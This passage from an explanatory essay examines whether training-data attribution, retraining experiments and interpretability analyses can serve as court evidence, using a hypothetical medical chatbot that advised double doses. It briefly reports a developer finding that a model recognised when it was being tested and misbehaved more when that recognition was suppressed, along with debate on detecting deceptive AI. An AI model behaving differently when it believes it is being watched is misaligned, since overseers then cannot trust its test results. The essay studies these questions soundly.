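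Some methods avoid assuming that training reached a minimum. They follow the model through its recorded training steps and estimate how the effect of one example carried through to the end. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, checked such estimates by repeating the training with one example left out of one step. Earlier methods had assumed a simple training procedure, although most developers use one called AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each parameter. On a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters, the correlation between the estimated and true rankings was between 0.16 and 0.33 with the wrong procedure, and between 0.28 and 0.67 with the right one. (A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.)

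The best results came from the lowest learning rate, meaning the smallest training steps. An expert in a lawsuit can't choose the learning rate, because the vendor set it when training the chatbot. The expert also needs records of the order in which the model saw the data, so the vendor should preserve its training logs as well as the model.

### Leaving out one example

In leave-one-out retraining, the analyst removes one example, trains the model again and compares the two models. This avoids the approximations in the influence function, but random variation can hide the effect of removing the example. Two runs on identical data can produce different models if, for example, they process the data in a different order.

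Suppose the share of double-dose answers has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across otherwise identical training runs, and a single document raises the share by half a point. If the analyst trains *r* models with the document and *r* without it, the difference between their averages has a standard error of 5 × √(2/*r*) points. For the document's effect to be twice its standard error, *r* must be 800, so testing one document takes 1,600 training runs. If a whole batch of documents raises the share by 50 points, a few runs with the batch and a few without it are enough to detect the effect.

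Leave-one-out retraining can also miss the combined effect of a group. If 40 documents in the batch all teach the chatbot to recommend catching up on missed doses, removing any one leaves 39 others, and the advice hardly changes. This is the same problem as the two merging fires, on a larger scale.

Adding up individual influence scores doesn't reliably give the effect of removing a whole batch of documents. Even for a simple average, the sum falls short of the true effect by the proportion of the data removed. If the suspect batch made up half the examples, the sum would be only half the true shift. In a language model, documents can also reinforce or counteract one another in ways the sum leaves out.

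### The linear datamodeling score

Researchers therefore also test attribution methods on larger removals. As Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, the linear datamodeling score measures whether an attribution method predicts the outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the data. For each subset, the prediction is the sum of the scores of the examples in it. The researchers rank the subsets by prediction and by actual result, then calculate the correlation between the two rankings. With *m* subsets and no ties,

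score = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / [*m*(*m*² − 1)]

where *d* is the difference between a subset's two ranks.

Suppose the vendor fine-tuned the chatbot on four batches, A to D, and an attribution method gives them scores of 6, 3, 1 and 0 for the harmful advice. An analyst retrains the chatbot on every pair of batches:

| Batches used | Predicted total | Double-dose answers | Predicted rank | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
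| A and B | 9 | 58% | 1 | 1 |
| A and C | 7 | 41% | 2 | 3 |
| A and D | 6 | 44% | 3 | 2 |
| B and C | 4 | 12% | 4 | 5 |
| B and D | 3 | 15% | 5 | 4 |
| C and D | 1 | 3% | 6 | 6 |

Four of the ranks are each off by one place, so Σ*d*² is 4, and the score is 1 − 24/210, or about 0.89. A random ordering would score at least this high one time in 60.

Even a perfect score doesn't prove but-for causation. Suppose batches A and B each teach the chatbot the catch-up rule, and the results from top to bottom are 60%, 59%, 58%, 57%, 56% and 3%. The order now matches the predictions exactly, so the score is 1. But if the vendor had left out only batch A, the chatbot would still have learned the rule from batch B, so the claim that the advice would not have happened without batch A is false.

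Calculating the score also takes hundreds of training runs, as Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) note in *DATE-LM*, a set of tests for attribution methods. An expert will therefore usually have to cite a score measured on a different model, which risks an analytical gap like the one in *Joiner*.

### Do the methods find the right documents?

Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence methods on behaviour whose source they had checked. They removed from a text corpus every sentence that their filters identified as containing a certain grammatical construction, then trained one model on the full corpus and another on the rest. Where only the first model had learned the construction, they used three influence methods to rank the training sentences by how much they contributed to that learning, and counted how many of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained the construction. They repeated the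 experiment with facts, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland.

These are the results for grammar from their largest training set, 5.6 billion tokens:

| Construction | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself" | 12% | 20% | 30% |
| Question order, as in "Which girls ran?" | 37% | 15% | 50% |
| Words that need a negative, such as "anymore" | 35% | 45% | 51% |
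| "There are" with a quantity, as in "There are few cars" | 77% | 78% | 86% |

For facts, the best method reached 35% on one body of text and 26% on another. A keyword search, which uses no information about the model, found the right sentences for reflexives every time. It matched the best influence method on question order and did worse on the other tests.

These percentages aren't exact error rates, because a sentence without the construction may still have helped the model learn it. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" might help a model learn to complete "The boy hurt himself". Sindlinger and colleagues cite a separate study in which removing influential sentences of this indirect kind harmed a model's grammar more than removing random ones. Other high-ranking sentences are less plausible influences. When the methods traced facts, some favoured fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October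 23.", apparently because a correction for unusually large gradients gave a single name more weight in a short text.

The facts also show how weak the but-for link can be. The researchers took one model's training text, an English Wikipedia dump, and removed the sentences that mentioned both halves of each fact, along with some that mentioned only one. The retrained model got only 261 wrong out of about 660 facts that the original model had got right. It could still infer or guess the rest from other text, or from sentences that the filters had missed. Finding a training sentence that states exactly what a chatbot said therefore does not show that the chatbot needed that sentence to say it.

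The largest of these models had only about 356 million parameters, and the researchers used one random seed for each amount of data. But results from larger models are no more reassuring. Sindlinger and colleagues cite work by Ruis and colleagues, who applied an influence method to models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters and found documents supporting a fact among the 500 highest-ranked in only 30–55% of cases. If the hospital's analyst submits a list of the ten highest-ranked documents, it may well omit the one that mattered.

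Yu and colleagues studied fine-tuning, which is closer to the hospital case. They taught a model with 4 billion parameters invented facts, such as the output of a made-up function, so only their own documents could be the source. A popular method called TRAK found about 90% of the right documents when one document taught each fact, but less than 10% when 50 documents did. The share found by a version of K-FAC fell from 70% to 45%. When the researchers added irrelevant documents worded like the test questions, TRAK found almost none of the right ones.

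They traced much of the problem to two steps in the calculation. Most methods average over every word in a document, although only a few words may carry the relevant fact. The usual measure of loss also gives little weight to words that the model already predicts well. If the model gives the right word a probability *p*,

usual gradient = (1 − *p*) × alternative gradient

where the alternative comes from a loss based on the odds of the right word. When *p* is 0.99, the usual gradient is only 1% as large. The better the model has learned the crucial word, the less that word contributes to the document's score.

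Using the alternative loss and counting only the highest-scoring words in each document raised the share of right documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. However, the best number of words to count varied between tasks. The researchers could identify it because they knew which documents were right, which an analyst investigating a real failure would not know.

Jiao and colleagues found a similar weakness when they hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones. On a scale where 1 means that every unsafe example ranks above every safe one, the attribution method LESS scored 0.63 on a model with 8 billion parameters. Its score fell to 0.37 when the researchers added examples in which a chatbot refuses a dangerous request. The score of a classifier built to detect unsafe text barely changed, from 0.83 to 0.82. In the hospital case, an attribution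 method might rank a leaflet saying "never double a dose" near the top, and the analyst might blame it even though it gave the right advice.

In all these tests, the researchers knew the right documents were somewhere in the data. An attribution method ranks whatever documents it receives, so some document will come first even if the harmful advice came from the hospital's standing instructions. These tests, like AuditBench, therefore don't measure the rate of false alarms when no document is at fault.

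### Twelve methods compared

Different attribution methods can also attribute the same answer to different documents. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods on seven language models, each fine-tuned for five tasks. The methods fall into four families, which compare gradients, the model's internal states, the meaning of texts (as measured by a separate model), or the words that texts share.

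The researchers took random pairs of documents and tested whether one method's scores could predict which document another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only between methods in the same family. Across families, it exceeded 65% only between methods based on shared words and methods based on meaning. The overall rankings from gradient-based methods had almost no correlation with those from meaning-based methods. Even the high accuracies may overstate agreement, because the researchers fitted a separate weight for each answer being explained. The weight could be negative, so two methods that ranked documents in opposite orders could still predict each other well.

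Some disagreement between attribution methods is expected because they measure different things. A gradient method such as an influence function tries to estimate what would happen if a document were missing from the training data, while a keyword search measures only resemblance. If the two point to different documents, either could be misleading, but only the influence function was designed to estimate a causal effect. Agreement between similar methods is only weak support for an attribution, because they share assumptions.

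Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could choose a method that supports the claim they want to make, even when other methods give negative results. The hospital wants to blame the vendor's documents, and the vendor wants to blame the company that built the underlying model. Each could probably find a published method that helped its case. The remedy is to choose the method before seeing any rankings and to disclose every method tried. The same remedy applies to the settings that change which circuit an analyst finds. A party with access to the training files or the attribution software could also tamper with them to get the ranking it wanted.

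### What happens when researchers retrain

Retraining can settle many disagreements between attribution methods. If two methods trace a failure to different documents, an analyst can remove each set in turn, retrain the model, and see which removal stops the behaviour.

Jiao and colleagues did this with planted falsehoods. They taught models, for example, to name Canada instead of Italy, and selected questions that a model answered with the planted falsehood in all five of its test runs. For each of 20 such names, they removed the ten examples that an attribution method ranked highest, and retrained the model. These are the results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters:

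| Method that chose the examples | False answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| Similarity of gradients, adjusted for their size | 1.0% |
| Similarity of the model's internal states | 20.2% |
| LESS | 23.0% |
| Keyword search | 27.3% |
| Similarity of gradients, unadjusted | 32.5% |

The best method did very well here, but no method was best on all three models in the experiment. The results also lack a control in which the researchers removed ten random examples. The training data contained roughly 60 false examples for each name, so removing ten left most of them in place, yet false answers fell by at least two-thirds whichever method chose the ten. Part of this fall may be ordinary variation between training runs, because the researchers had picked questions that the first model always got wrong. A second model trained on the same data might have got some of them right.

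Their safety experiment has the same weakness. After training on data that included 97 unsafe examples, the 8-billion-parameter model gave seriously harmful answers to 40.7% of one set of test prompts. Removing the 30 examples that LESS ranked highest reduced this to 22.7%, but a model trained on none of the unsafe examples gave harmful answers 32.0% of the time. Removing 30 unsafe examples should not make a model safer than removing all 97, so at least some of the improvement was probably chance.

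Yu and colleagues repeated their retraining with eight random seeds. When they removed the documents that TRAK ranked highest for a set of facts, the model's accuracy on those facts fell by 8%. When they used the alternative loss to choose the documents, it fell by 40%. Averaging over several runs makes this better evidence that the second ranking identified more important documents than the first, but it doesn't show that any particular document was necessary.

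### An experiment for the hospital case

Claims about pretraining data, the huge body of text from which a model first learns language, will usually depend on estimates, because nobody will retrain a large commercial model from scratch to settle one patient's claim. Fine-tuning data is much easier to test because it is smaller, the vendor can start again from the model as it was before fine-tuning, and the suspect batch is already a separate set of files. Jiao and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on roughly 10,000 examples in about 24 hours, using one graphics processor.

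The hospital's analyst could ask the vendor, or an independent laboratory with access to the model, to repeat the update in four ways. Each version would need five runs with different random seeds, and the standing instructions and reference material would stay the same throughout. Each retrained chatbot would then answer 200 new questions about missed doses of blood thinners. A pharmacist would classify the answers without knowing which model wrote them. The results might look like this:

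| Version of the update | Double-dose answers across five runs |
|---|---|
| Complete | 55–65% |
| Without the suspect batch | 2–6% |
| Without a random set of documents of the same size | 54–64% |
| With the dosing errors in the batch corrected | 2–6% |

These results would strongly support the claim that the batch caused the advice. If the batch made no difference, all 252 ways of dividing the first ten results into two groups of five would be equally likely, and only one of them puts the five highest rates in the group trained on the complete update. The third version shows that the effect doesn't come simply from removing that many documents. The fourth comes closest to the legal question, because it compares what the vendor did with what a careful vendor would have done.

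The analyst can then apply the relative risk calculation that courts use in drug cases. If the average rate is 60% with the batch and 4% without it, the relative risk is 15. On the usual assumptions, the chance that the batch caused a given piece of double-dose advice is then (15 − 1)/15, or about 93%. If removing the batch had only halved the rate, to 30%, the chance would be 50%, just too low for a claimant with no other evidence.

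If the rate stayed near 60% without the batch, the result would be harder to interpret. The batch might be irrelevant, or the chatbot might have learned the same rule from another batch. The analyst would have to remove both batches, and also try training the previous version of the chatbot on only the suspect batch. If even the complete update rarely produced the bad advice in new runs, the original failure may have depended on chance events in training. Someone might then be able to use the vendor's logs to repeat the original run more exactly.

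Retraining does better than influence scores on most of the *Daubert* factors:

| Factor | Influence scores | Removal and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Researchers have tested them, with mixed results | Directly tests the disputed claim |
| Error rate | Varies widely with the task and method | The analyst can estimate it from repeated runs and random removals |
| Peer review | Many published papers, some of them critical | Researchers use it to check other methods |
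| Standards | No agreed choice of method, loss or damping | No agreed protocol, but fewer choices to make |
| General acceptance | Common in research, though what the scores measure is disputed | Little dispute about the principle |

Influence scores are still useful for deciding what to remove. If the update contained 50 batches, an analyst could use the scores to choose which few to test first, then retrain the model without them to see whether they caused the advice. An expert who has only the scores can say that the method ranked a batch highly and how often the method is wrong, but should not testify that the batch caused the advice.

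Even good retraining results apply only to the data the analyst removed. If the batch combined leaflets from eight publishers and the patient sued one of them, her expert would have to remove only that publisher's leaflets and retrain. If the model still gave the advice, the expert would then need to train on that publisher's leaflets without the other seven publishers' leaflets, to find out whether the defendant's leaflets alone could have produced the advice.

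## Peer review, general acceptance and the record in court

Retraining would give the hospital's analyst direct evidence about the chatbot, but the vendor's lawyers could still ask whether anyone outside the lawsuit had checked the method. Two of the *Daubert* factors, peer review and general acceptance, address that question. The Supreme Court valued peer review because scrutiny by other scientists makes it more likely that someone will find a method's flaws, so the value of a review depends on what the reviewers do.

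Interpretability researchers publish mainly through conferences, preprints and the reports of AI companies. In their overview of methods, Barez and colleagues rely on so much unreviewed work that they colour-code the citations to show which items were formally published. Conference reviewers are also overloaded. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, note that submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, rose from 1,420 in 2013 to 21,575 in 2025, and that reviewers often lack the time or resources to run a paper's code. If an expert says a method is peer reviewed, the court usually learns only that a few specialists found the written account convincing.

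### Running the code behind the papers

Bai and colleagues built an AI agent that checks interpretability research by running its code. They tried it on 30 projects, ten of which were published work by human researchers. AI agents produced the other 20, half by repeating known studies and half by investigating open questions, such as how a model recognises sarcasm.

The checking agent worked through a list of pass-or-fail items. It compared each project's plan, code, results and conclusions to check coherence. It ran the code and then tried to repeat the experiment without seeing the original report to check reproducibility. It also tested whether the findings held for another model or new data. It checked every project three times, and a failure in any run meant the item failed overall.

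| Check | Projects that failed |
|---|---|
| At least one reproducibility item | Over 90% |
| At least one coherence item | 80% |
| Reporting the uncertainty of the main results | 80% |
| Justifying the main choices and conclusions | 23.3% |

Some of the failures were serious. One AI-written report said its results "strongly" supported a proposed circuit, although the circuit had recovered −4.2% of the model's performance. In another project, disabling the circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of disabling random components. A third reported a correlation of 0.66, but the checking agent got 0.72, because the original code used only the first 20 examples, which the project did not disclose. Among the human projects, one lacked the code for two of its reported experiments, and another included a file that would not open.

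The figure of over 90% does not mean that nine in ten published findings are wrong. AI agents produced two-thirds of the projects. The reproducibility items also covered untidy code, such as a block that repeated an earlier one, and on that item the checking agent agreed with human judges only 30–40% of the time. A long list of items also makes at least one failure likely. If the agent wrongly failed 5% of items, independently, a flawless project would have about a 40% chance of failing at least one of ten.

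The human projects passed 78.9% of items on average, slightly more than the AI agents' projects, at about 75%. But only four of the ten human projects failed the item on reporting uncertainty, compared with all 20 of the AI agents' projects.

The checking agent agreed with human judges on more than 80% of items. It found 67 of the 87 problems they identified and another 51 they had missed. However, the judges were three of the paper's own authors, and only one of them assessed each project. Reading a project without running its code was a much less reliable way to judge whether the work was sound. An agent limited to reading agreed with the judges only about 45% of the time, mostly because it marked work it could not check as failing.

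The judges needed an average of 3.35 hours for a human project, which may be the most useful number for a lawsuit. If the patient's analyst cites a published study to support a method, the hospital's expert can probably rerun the study's code in a day. A court should give the citation less weight if the code is missing or the result changes.

### A proposal for continuous review

Peer review usually ends at publication, but researchers often find a paper's problems later. Lan and colleagues give the example of the well-known circuit for choosing the right name in a sentence. A researcher retested it with a stricter method and found that it recovered only a fraction of the original effect. The researcher reported this in a comment on LessWrong, an online forum, so an expert who searched only published papers would miss it.

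Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers could, at any time, attach failed replications, negative results and small corrections to a particular claim or graph. Contributors would build a public record of their reviews, which might encourage them to do work that rarely leads to a paper. Users would also propose guidelines and debate them, citing experiments, and professional auditors could adopt the ones that survived. Software would track which assumptions each claim depends on and warn anyone following the claim if one of them turned out to be false.

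They illustrate an audit with an invented study of a model that reads patients' symptoms and flags possible heart attacks. The auditors rerun the experiments and get similar results, but notice that the study measured only the probability of the label "urgent". When they recalculate using the difference between the scores for "urgent" and "non urgent", several supposedly important components have almost no effect, or the opposite effect. The auditors reject the study's main claim even though they reproduced its results.

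Lan and colleagues defend setting standards now against the objection that the field is too young, and that early rules would discourage new methods or soon be out of date. They say the guidelines would be minimal and open to revision, and that general techniques such as activation patching are likely to last. They also argue that working in practice, for instance by steering a model successfully, is not enough to prove a method, because someone still has to define success and test it under realistic conditions. This second argument is convincing for court evidence, because a method that steers a model well may still misidentify the cause of a past answer.

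A platform like this could create new problems in litigation. The vendor's engineers would probably qualify as experts on it, and they could vote for guidelines that suited their employer. Lan and colleagues suggest filtering votes by the quality of the reasoning behind them, but contributors would also need to disclose their interests. If guidelines can change at any time, an analyst must record which version applied when the work began. The proposal is also untested. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they have yet to recruit the active users it depends on, or to settle who would govern the guidelines and how to enforce them.

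### When the developer writes the report

Some of the most advanced work on model internals appears in system cards, the documents that developers publish with new models to describe their tests. Lan and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example of steering in practice. Anthropic's researchers noticed that the model often recognised when someone was testing it. When they suppressed internal representations linked to this recognition, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. Because the researchers intervened, their result is better evidence than a list of active features. Anthropic has not released the model's weights, however, so outsiders can try the method on an open model but cannot repeat the finding.

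Courts have already faced this problem with TrueAllele, a DNA program whose developer, Mark Perlin, thought its mathematics made testing unnecessary. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) compares two rulings on whether defendants could see the program's source code. In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California appeals court refused access, partly because peer-reviewed studies had already validated the program. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey court ordered disclosure, pointing out that Perlin had written six of the seven studies before it and had a financial interest in the program.

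The New Jersey defendant could cite FST, a similar program. After a court ordered its developers to disclose the code, reviewers found that it ignored some of the less informative DNA data, which could exaggerate the evidence of guilt. The documentation had not mentioned this. Even so, judges refused access to TrueAllele's code in 21 of the 24 disputes that Cen and colleagues found. The researchers describe a "Catch-22" in which litigants cannot show why they need access without first having it.

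Suppose the hospital's vendor publishes a report in which a circuit analysis clears its documents of blame. The patient's expert should be able to rerun the analysis on the version of the chatbot that answered her. Cen and colleagues argue that one kind of access can often replace another, so instead of receiving the weights, the expert might work on the vendor's computers, with enough processing time to try other settings. Judges can protect trade secrets by sealing records, limiting who sees them or examining them in private (Drug and Device Law Blog, 2026). If the vendor refuses every such arrangement, a court should treat the report as an untested statement by an interested party.

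A report is more credible when its author accepts blame. If the vendor's engineers had written that the new documents probably caused the bad advice, the patient could generally use that statement against the vendor, but she would still need to show that the engineers had good grounds for it.

### Who has to accept what?

In a state that follows *Frye*, general acceptance can decide whether the jury hears the evidence. Whether a method is generally accepted depends on how the judge describes what scientists must accept. In *Frye*, the expert inferred lying from changes in blood pressure. Scientists accepted that an instrument could measure blood pressure, but not that the measurement revealed a lie.

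Interpretability evidence involves a similar step from measurement to conclusion:

| Claim | Acceptance among researchers |
|---|---|
| Changing an internal value and rerunning the model shows whether that value can affect the output | Little dispute |
| Features and circuits can suggest useful hypotheses about a model | Common in research, though people disagree about which methods are worth using |
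| A feature or circuit analysis can establish why a model gave one particular answer | No sign of general acceptance |

The patient's lawyers will want the judge to ask about the first claim, and the hospital's lawyers about the third. The judge should ask about whichever claim the expert will make to the jury.

Leading researchers disagree about what the field can deliver. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that people need to understand AI systems before those systems become overwhelmingly powerful, and set a goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. Barez and colleagues, including the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, argue that safety measures based only on behaviour fail against sophisticated problems such as deception, and that studying models' internal mechanisms could lead to more reliable control.

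However, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that the field is unlikely to produce highly reliable safeguards, though he still considers it useful as one layer of defence. Lan and colleagues cite a 2025 review in which leading specialists warned that studies without extensive validation leave a lot of room for subjective interpretation. Barez and colleagues themselves say it is unclear whether current methods are sufficient for the failures that behavioural tests miss.

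The optimists are mostly describing what the field could achieve, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Amodei's target implies that the methods were not yet reliable enough in 2025. None of these statements supports the claim that researchers now generally accept feature analysis as proof of what caused a single incident. The statements are also not all independent, because three people, including Barez and Lan, helped write both the survey and the proposal for continuous review.

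General acceptance depends as much on which community a court consults as on which claim it asks about. A court that consults only the people who use a technique will usually hear that it works. Bitemark analysis was "once widely accepted", according to the Justice Speakers Institute, which trains judges. In *People v. Marx* (1975), a California court admitted it even though there was no established science of identifying people by their bites, and later courts cited such rulings as a reason to admit more bitemark evidence. The dentists who practised the method accepted it, but PCAST later found it far from valid.

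Adoption by institutions has the same weakness. In the STRmix case, the Sixth Circuit counted use by the FBI and other government laboratories as evidence of acceptance. *When AI Becomes Evidence* (MacKenzie, 2026) distinguishes use from acceptance for facial recognition. Many police forces use it, but in *People v. Carrington* (2018) the prosecution's own expert said the technology was "in its infancy" and that police did not rely on it alone to identify anyone. If every large AI company used sparse autoencoders, that would show the companies found them useful, perhaps only for generating ideas.

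For interpretability evidence, the relevant community should therefore include statisticians, specialists in causal inference and machine-learning researchers who do not build the tools. Unlike the bitemark dentists, interpretability researchers publish many of the harshest tests of their own methods. This can count against them under the *Frye* test, because open argument about errors makes their field look divided next to one that may look unanimous because it never measures its errors. A judge should ask what the disagreement is about and whether it affects the claim in the case.

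### What courts have decided so far

As of early December 2026, no published ruling appears to have decided whether training-data attribution scores or readings of a model's internals are admissible to explain an AI system's behaviour. A trial court may have addressed the question in an order that attracted no attention, but there is no recognised precedent.

The closest dispute is a copyright suit in San Francisco, in which authors are suing Databricks and MosaicML over AI models and a collection of books called Books3. *Mosaic Copyright Defendants* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that in July the companies asked the judge to exclude a witness who had used ChatGPT to assess whether a model had memorised works, saying he had merely repeated its answers. *Authors* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that in August, authors in what appears to be the same case replied that their expert knew how language models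 are trained, and that using one as a testing tool was no reason to exclude him. The judge will hear arguments on December 18 about whether to decide the Mosaic case without a trial, according to PayAuthors' *Summary judgment hearing in the authors' Books3 suit against Databricks and MosaicML* (2026).

Memorisation evidence resembles training-data attribution because it links a model to particular texts. But this expert's opinion appears to rest on ChatGPT's judgements and not to use influence functions, retraining or the model's activations. To measure how often the method is wrong, researchers would need to give ChatGPT passages that a model had memorised and others that were not in that model's training data, without labelling them. The expert also says that the model memorised the authors' styles, which is harder to establish because a model could learn a style from imitators or reviews.

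A long word-for-word match is much easier to interpret. In its 2023 complaint against Microsoft and OpenAI, *The New York Times* described giving ChatGPT the start of an article and getting back hundreds of words that closely followed the original, which coincidence can't plausibly explain. In the hospital case, "double the next dose" is short and could have come from many documents, so a match would prove very little.

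An earlier copyright case, *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, shows how a judge may treat experts on training data. Ross, a legal research start-up, had trained its software on questions and answers that Thomson Reuters said were copied from its Westlaw service. The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware (2024) admitted an expert's comparison of the language in the two sets of texts. The judge accepted that the analysis "may not be perfectly replicable" because it involved some qualitative judgements, but found that the expert had explained his approach and that it was reasonable. The court also rejected a challenge to another expert, whose report described the contents of the training data.

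The patient's lawyers could cite the ruling on the language comparison to argue that a feature analysis need not be perfectly repeatable either. The analogy is weak, because jurors can read two passages and judge their similarity for themselves, but they cannot tell from a list of activations whether the analyst chose the right label. The experts in *Ross* were also describing texts, not explaining how those texts had changed a model's behaviour. A federal appeals court later ruled against Ross and stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

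Most copyright suits have not needed attribution evidence. The law firm Troutman (2025) notes that in two rulings on training and fair use that year, the authors had not claimed that the models' outputs were substantially similar to their books. They objected to the copying involved in training, which they could prove without tracing any output to its source. Outputs matter more in the music publishers' suit against Anthropic over song lyrics. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reported, though, that at a hearing in October 2026 the judge complained that she could not get clear answers about which kinds of output were in dispute. No expert can say which outputs to trace until the parties settle that.

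Settlements also limit the court record. Cen and colleagues found that companies often settled when courts ordered them to disclose how an automated system worked and the material revealed clear flaws. The most informative evidence may therefore never lead to a ruling.

A judge who faces interpretability evidence for the first time may look for guidance to rulings on DNA software. *AI Takes the Stand* reports that courts have found such programs reliable where experts could calculate error rates and compare the results with those of other programs, and where earlier courts had admitted them. But earlier admission supports reliability only if the earlier judge examined the program's tests. Baker and Hobart (2025), in *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of the federal judges' manual, advise courts to examine each AI system and its use in the case, even as precedents accumulate.

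## Applying a method to one incident and reporting the result

A method with an excellent record can still give a wrong result in the hospital case. PCAST's second requirement, validity as applied, is that the analyst used the method properly on this chatbot and that the method's earlier tests were similar enough to this case for their results to apply.

### The right chatbot, failure and analyst

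The analyst first needs the version of the chatbot that answered the patient, which means the model's weights, the hospital's standing instructions, the reference material the chatbot could look up, and the settings that control how randomly it picks words. The analyst should then rerun the logged conversation to check that this copy still makes the error. If it recommends a double dose in 120 of 200 reruns, the error is a regular behavior that needs explaining. If it does so only once in 200, the error was mostly chance, and a feature that is equally active in all 200 reruns cannot explain why one of them came out differently.

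The tools also have to match the model version. An analyst who trained a sparse autoencoder on the chatbot before the update can't assume that feature 4,812 means the same thing afterwards, because fine-tuning may have changed how the model uses that direction.

The failure should also resemble the failures in the tests. For fingerprints, PCAST wanted examiners to verify that the crime-scene print was similar in quality to the prints in the validation studies. Nobody has settled which differences matter for chatbots, but the contrast between planted and natural faults suggests that how the fault arose is one of them. Model size and the number of plausible rival causes may also matter. An analyst who relies on tests with planted faults should say so, and explain why a dosing error that nobody planted should be as easy to trace.

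PCAST also wanted examiners to prove, on proficiency tests with known answers, that they could use the method. Someone may have published widely on sparse autoencoders without taking such a test. A colleague could set one fairly easily with ten copies of an open model, giving bad documents to some and bad instructions to others, and asking the analyst to name the cause in each case. Ten cases are too few to establish an error rate, but they could expose an analyst who can't do the job.

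Some of PCAST's other advice on fingerprints applies here almost unchanged. Examiners should write down the features of the crime-scene print before they see the suspect's, because people find resemblances more easily once they know what to look for. The patient's analyst should likewise record which features look responsible before reading the vendor's documents. Examiners should also disclose anything they knew about the case that might have swayed them, so an analyst who knows that the patient is suing the vendor and not the hospital should disclose that.

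A protocol recorded in advance helps only if the other side can check the work against it. Federal civil procedure already requires retained experts to hand over a report of their opinions, their reasons and the data they considered. For a feature analysis, the opposing expert also needs the code, the autoencoder, the unsuccessful runs and enough access to the chatbot to repeat the experiment.

### Where the analytical gap opens

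*Joiner* lets a judge exclude an opinion when there is too great a gap between the data and the conclusion. In the hospital case, the conclusion that the vendor's documents were to blame rests on several claims, and each needs different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The method usually finds the cause in test models | Blind tests with known answers |
| It also works on medical chatbots like this one | Blind tests on other versions of the vendor's chatbot |
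| Feature 4,812 affects double-dose advice in the version the patient used | Suppressing it on new questions, with random directions as a control |
| The feature affected the answer she received | Suppressing it in many replays of her conversation |
| The vendor's documents caused the advice | Retraining without the documents |

An expert with published tests and a good suppression experiment may testify as though these showed that the documents were at fault. That would be an unsupported inference from how the model works now to how it came to work that way. The feature could have been in the underlying model all along, with no effect on dosing advice until the hospital changed its standing instructions.

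An expert who has not run a retraining experiment can still support the inference, for example by showing that the pre-update version, given the same instructions and reference material, gives good advice and barely uses the feature. A resemblance between the feature's label and the title of one of the documents would be only weak support.

### The proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 governs expert witnesses, so a party might try to avoid it by not calling one. The committee that drafts the federal evidence rules has studied this problem since 2023. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, the committee's chair, Judge Jesse Furman (2026), gives the example of a witness who presents a facial recognition result after pressing the button, with no idea how the system works.

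In August 2025, the committee released its first solution, a new Rule 707, for comment. The rule would have applied Rule 702's four requirements to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert if the same conclusion from a witness would have counted as expert testimony. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. A few saw no problem to solve yet, but many, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, said parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Commenters also disagreed about whether courts should ever admit such evidence without an expert.

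In May 2026 the committee redrafted the rule to cover only artificial intelligence, and added a requirement to notify the other side. The redraft keeps the four requirements and ordinarily requires the proponent to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In "exceptional circumstances" the judge could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The rule would still let the proponent put the AI's output before the jury without calling an expert at trial, because the expert would have to satisfy only the judge.

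In *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, Lawyers for Civil Justice, a coalition of companies and defence lawyers, urged the committee to ask whether the other side can meaningfully test machine-generated evidence at trial when there is no expert to cross-examine. The coalition's members have a stake in the answer, but the committee concedes the point in its draft note and suggests that judges warn jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable because a machine produced it.

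The draft note also lists what a judge would usually consider:

- whether the inputs, including the training data, suit the case;
- whether anyone has validated the process in circumstances similar enough to the case;
- what records the system keeps and deletes, and whether others can reproduce or audit its output;
- whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated it, and whether the opponent and outside evaluators can get access, for example through research licences;
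- whether the opponent knows as much about how the process works as a human expert would have to disclose.

These would be good questions for the patient's analyst even under the existing rules. The vendor may have tested its own interpretability tool thousands of times, but if every test used planted quirks and no outsider could repeat them, the tool would do poorly on similarity and independence.

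The redraft is not in force. According to Furman, the committee would have to publish it for another round of comments before going further, and the committee decided to consult technology experts first. Proskauer, a law firm, reports that the committee's parent body agreed in June to take no action for now. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect, so the second half of 2029 at the earliest.

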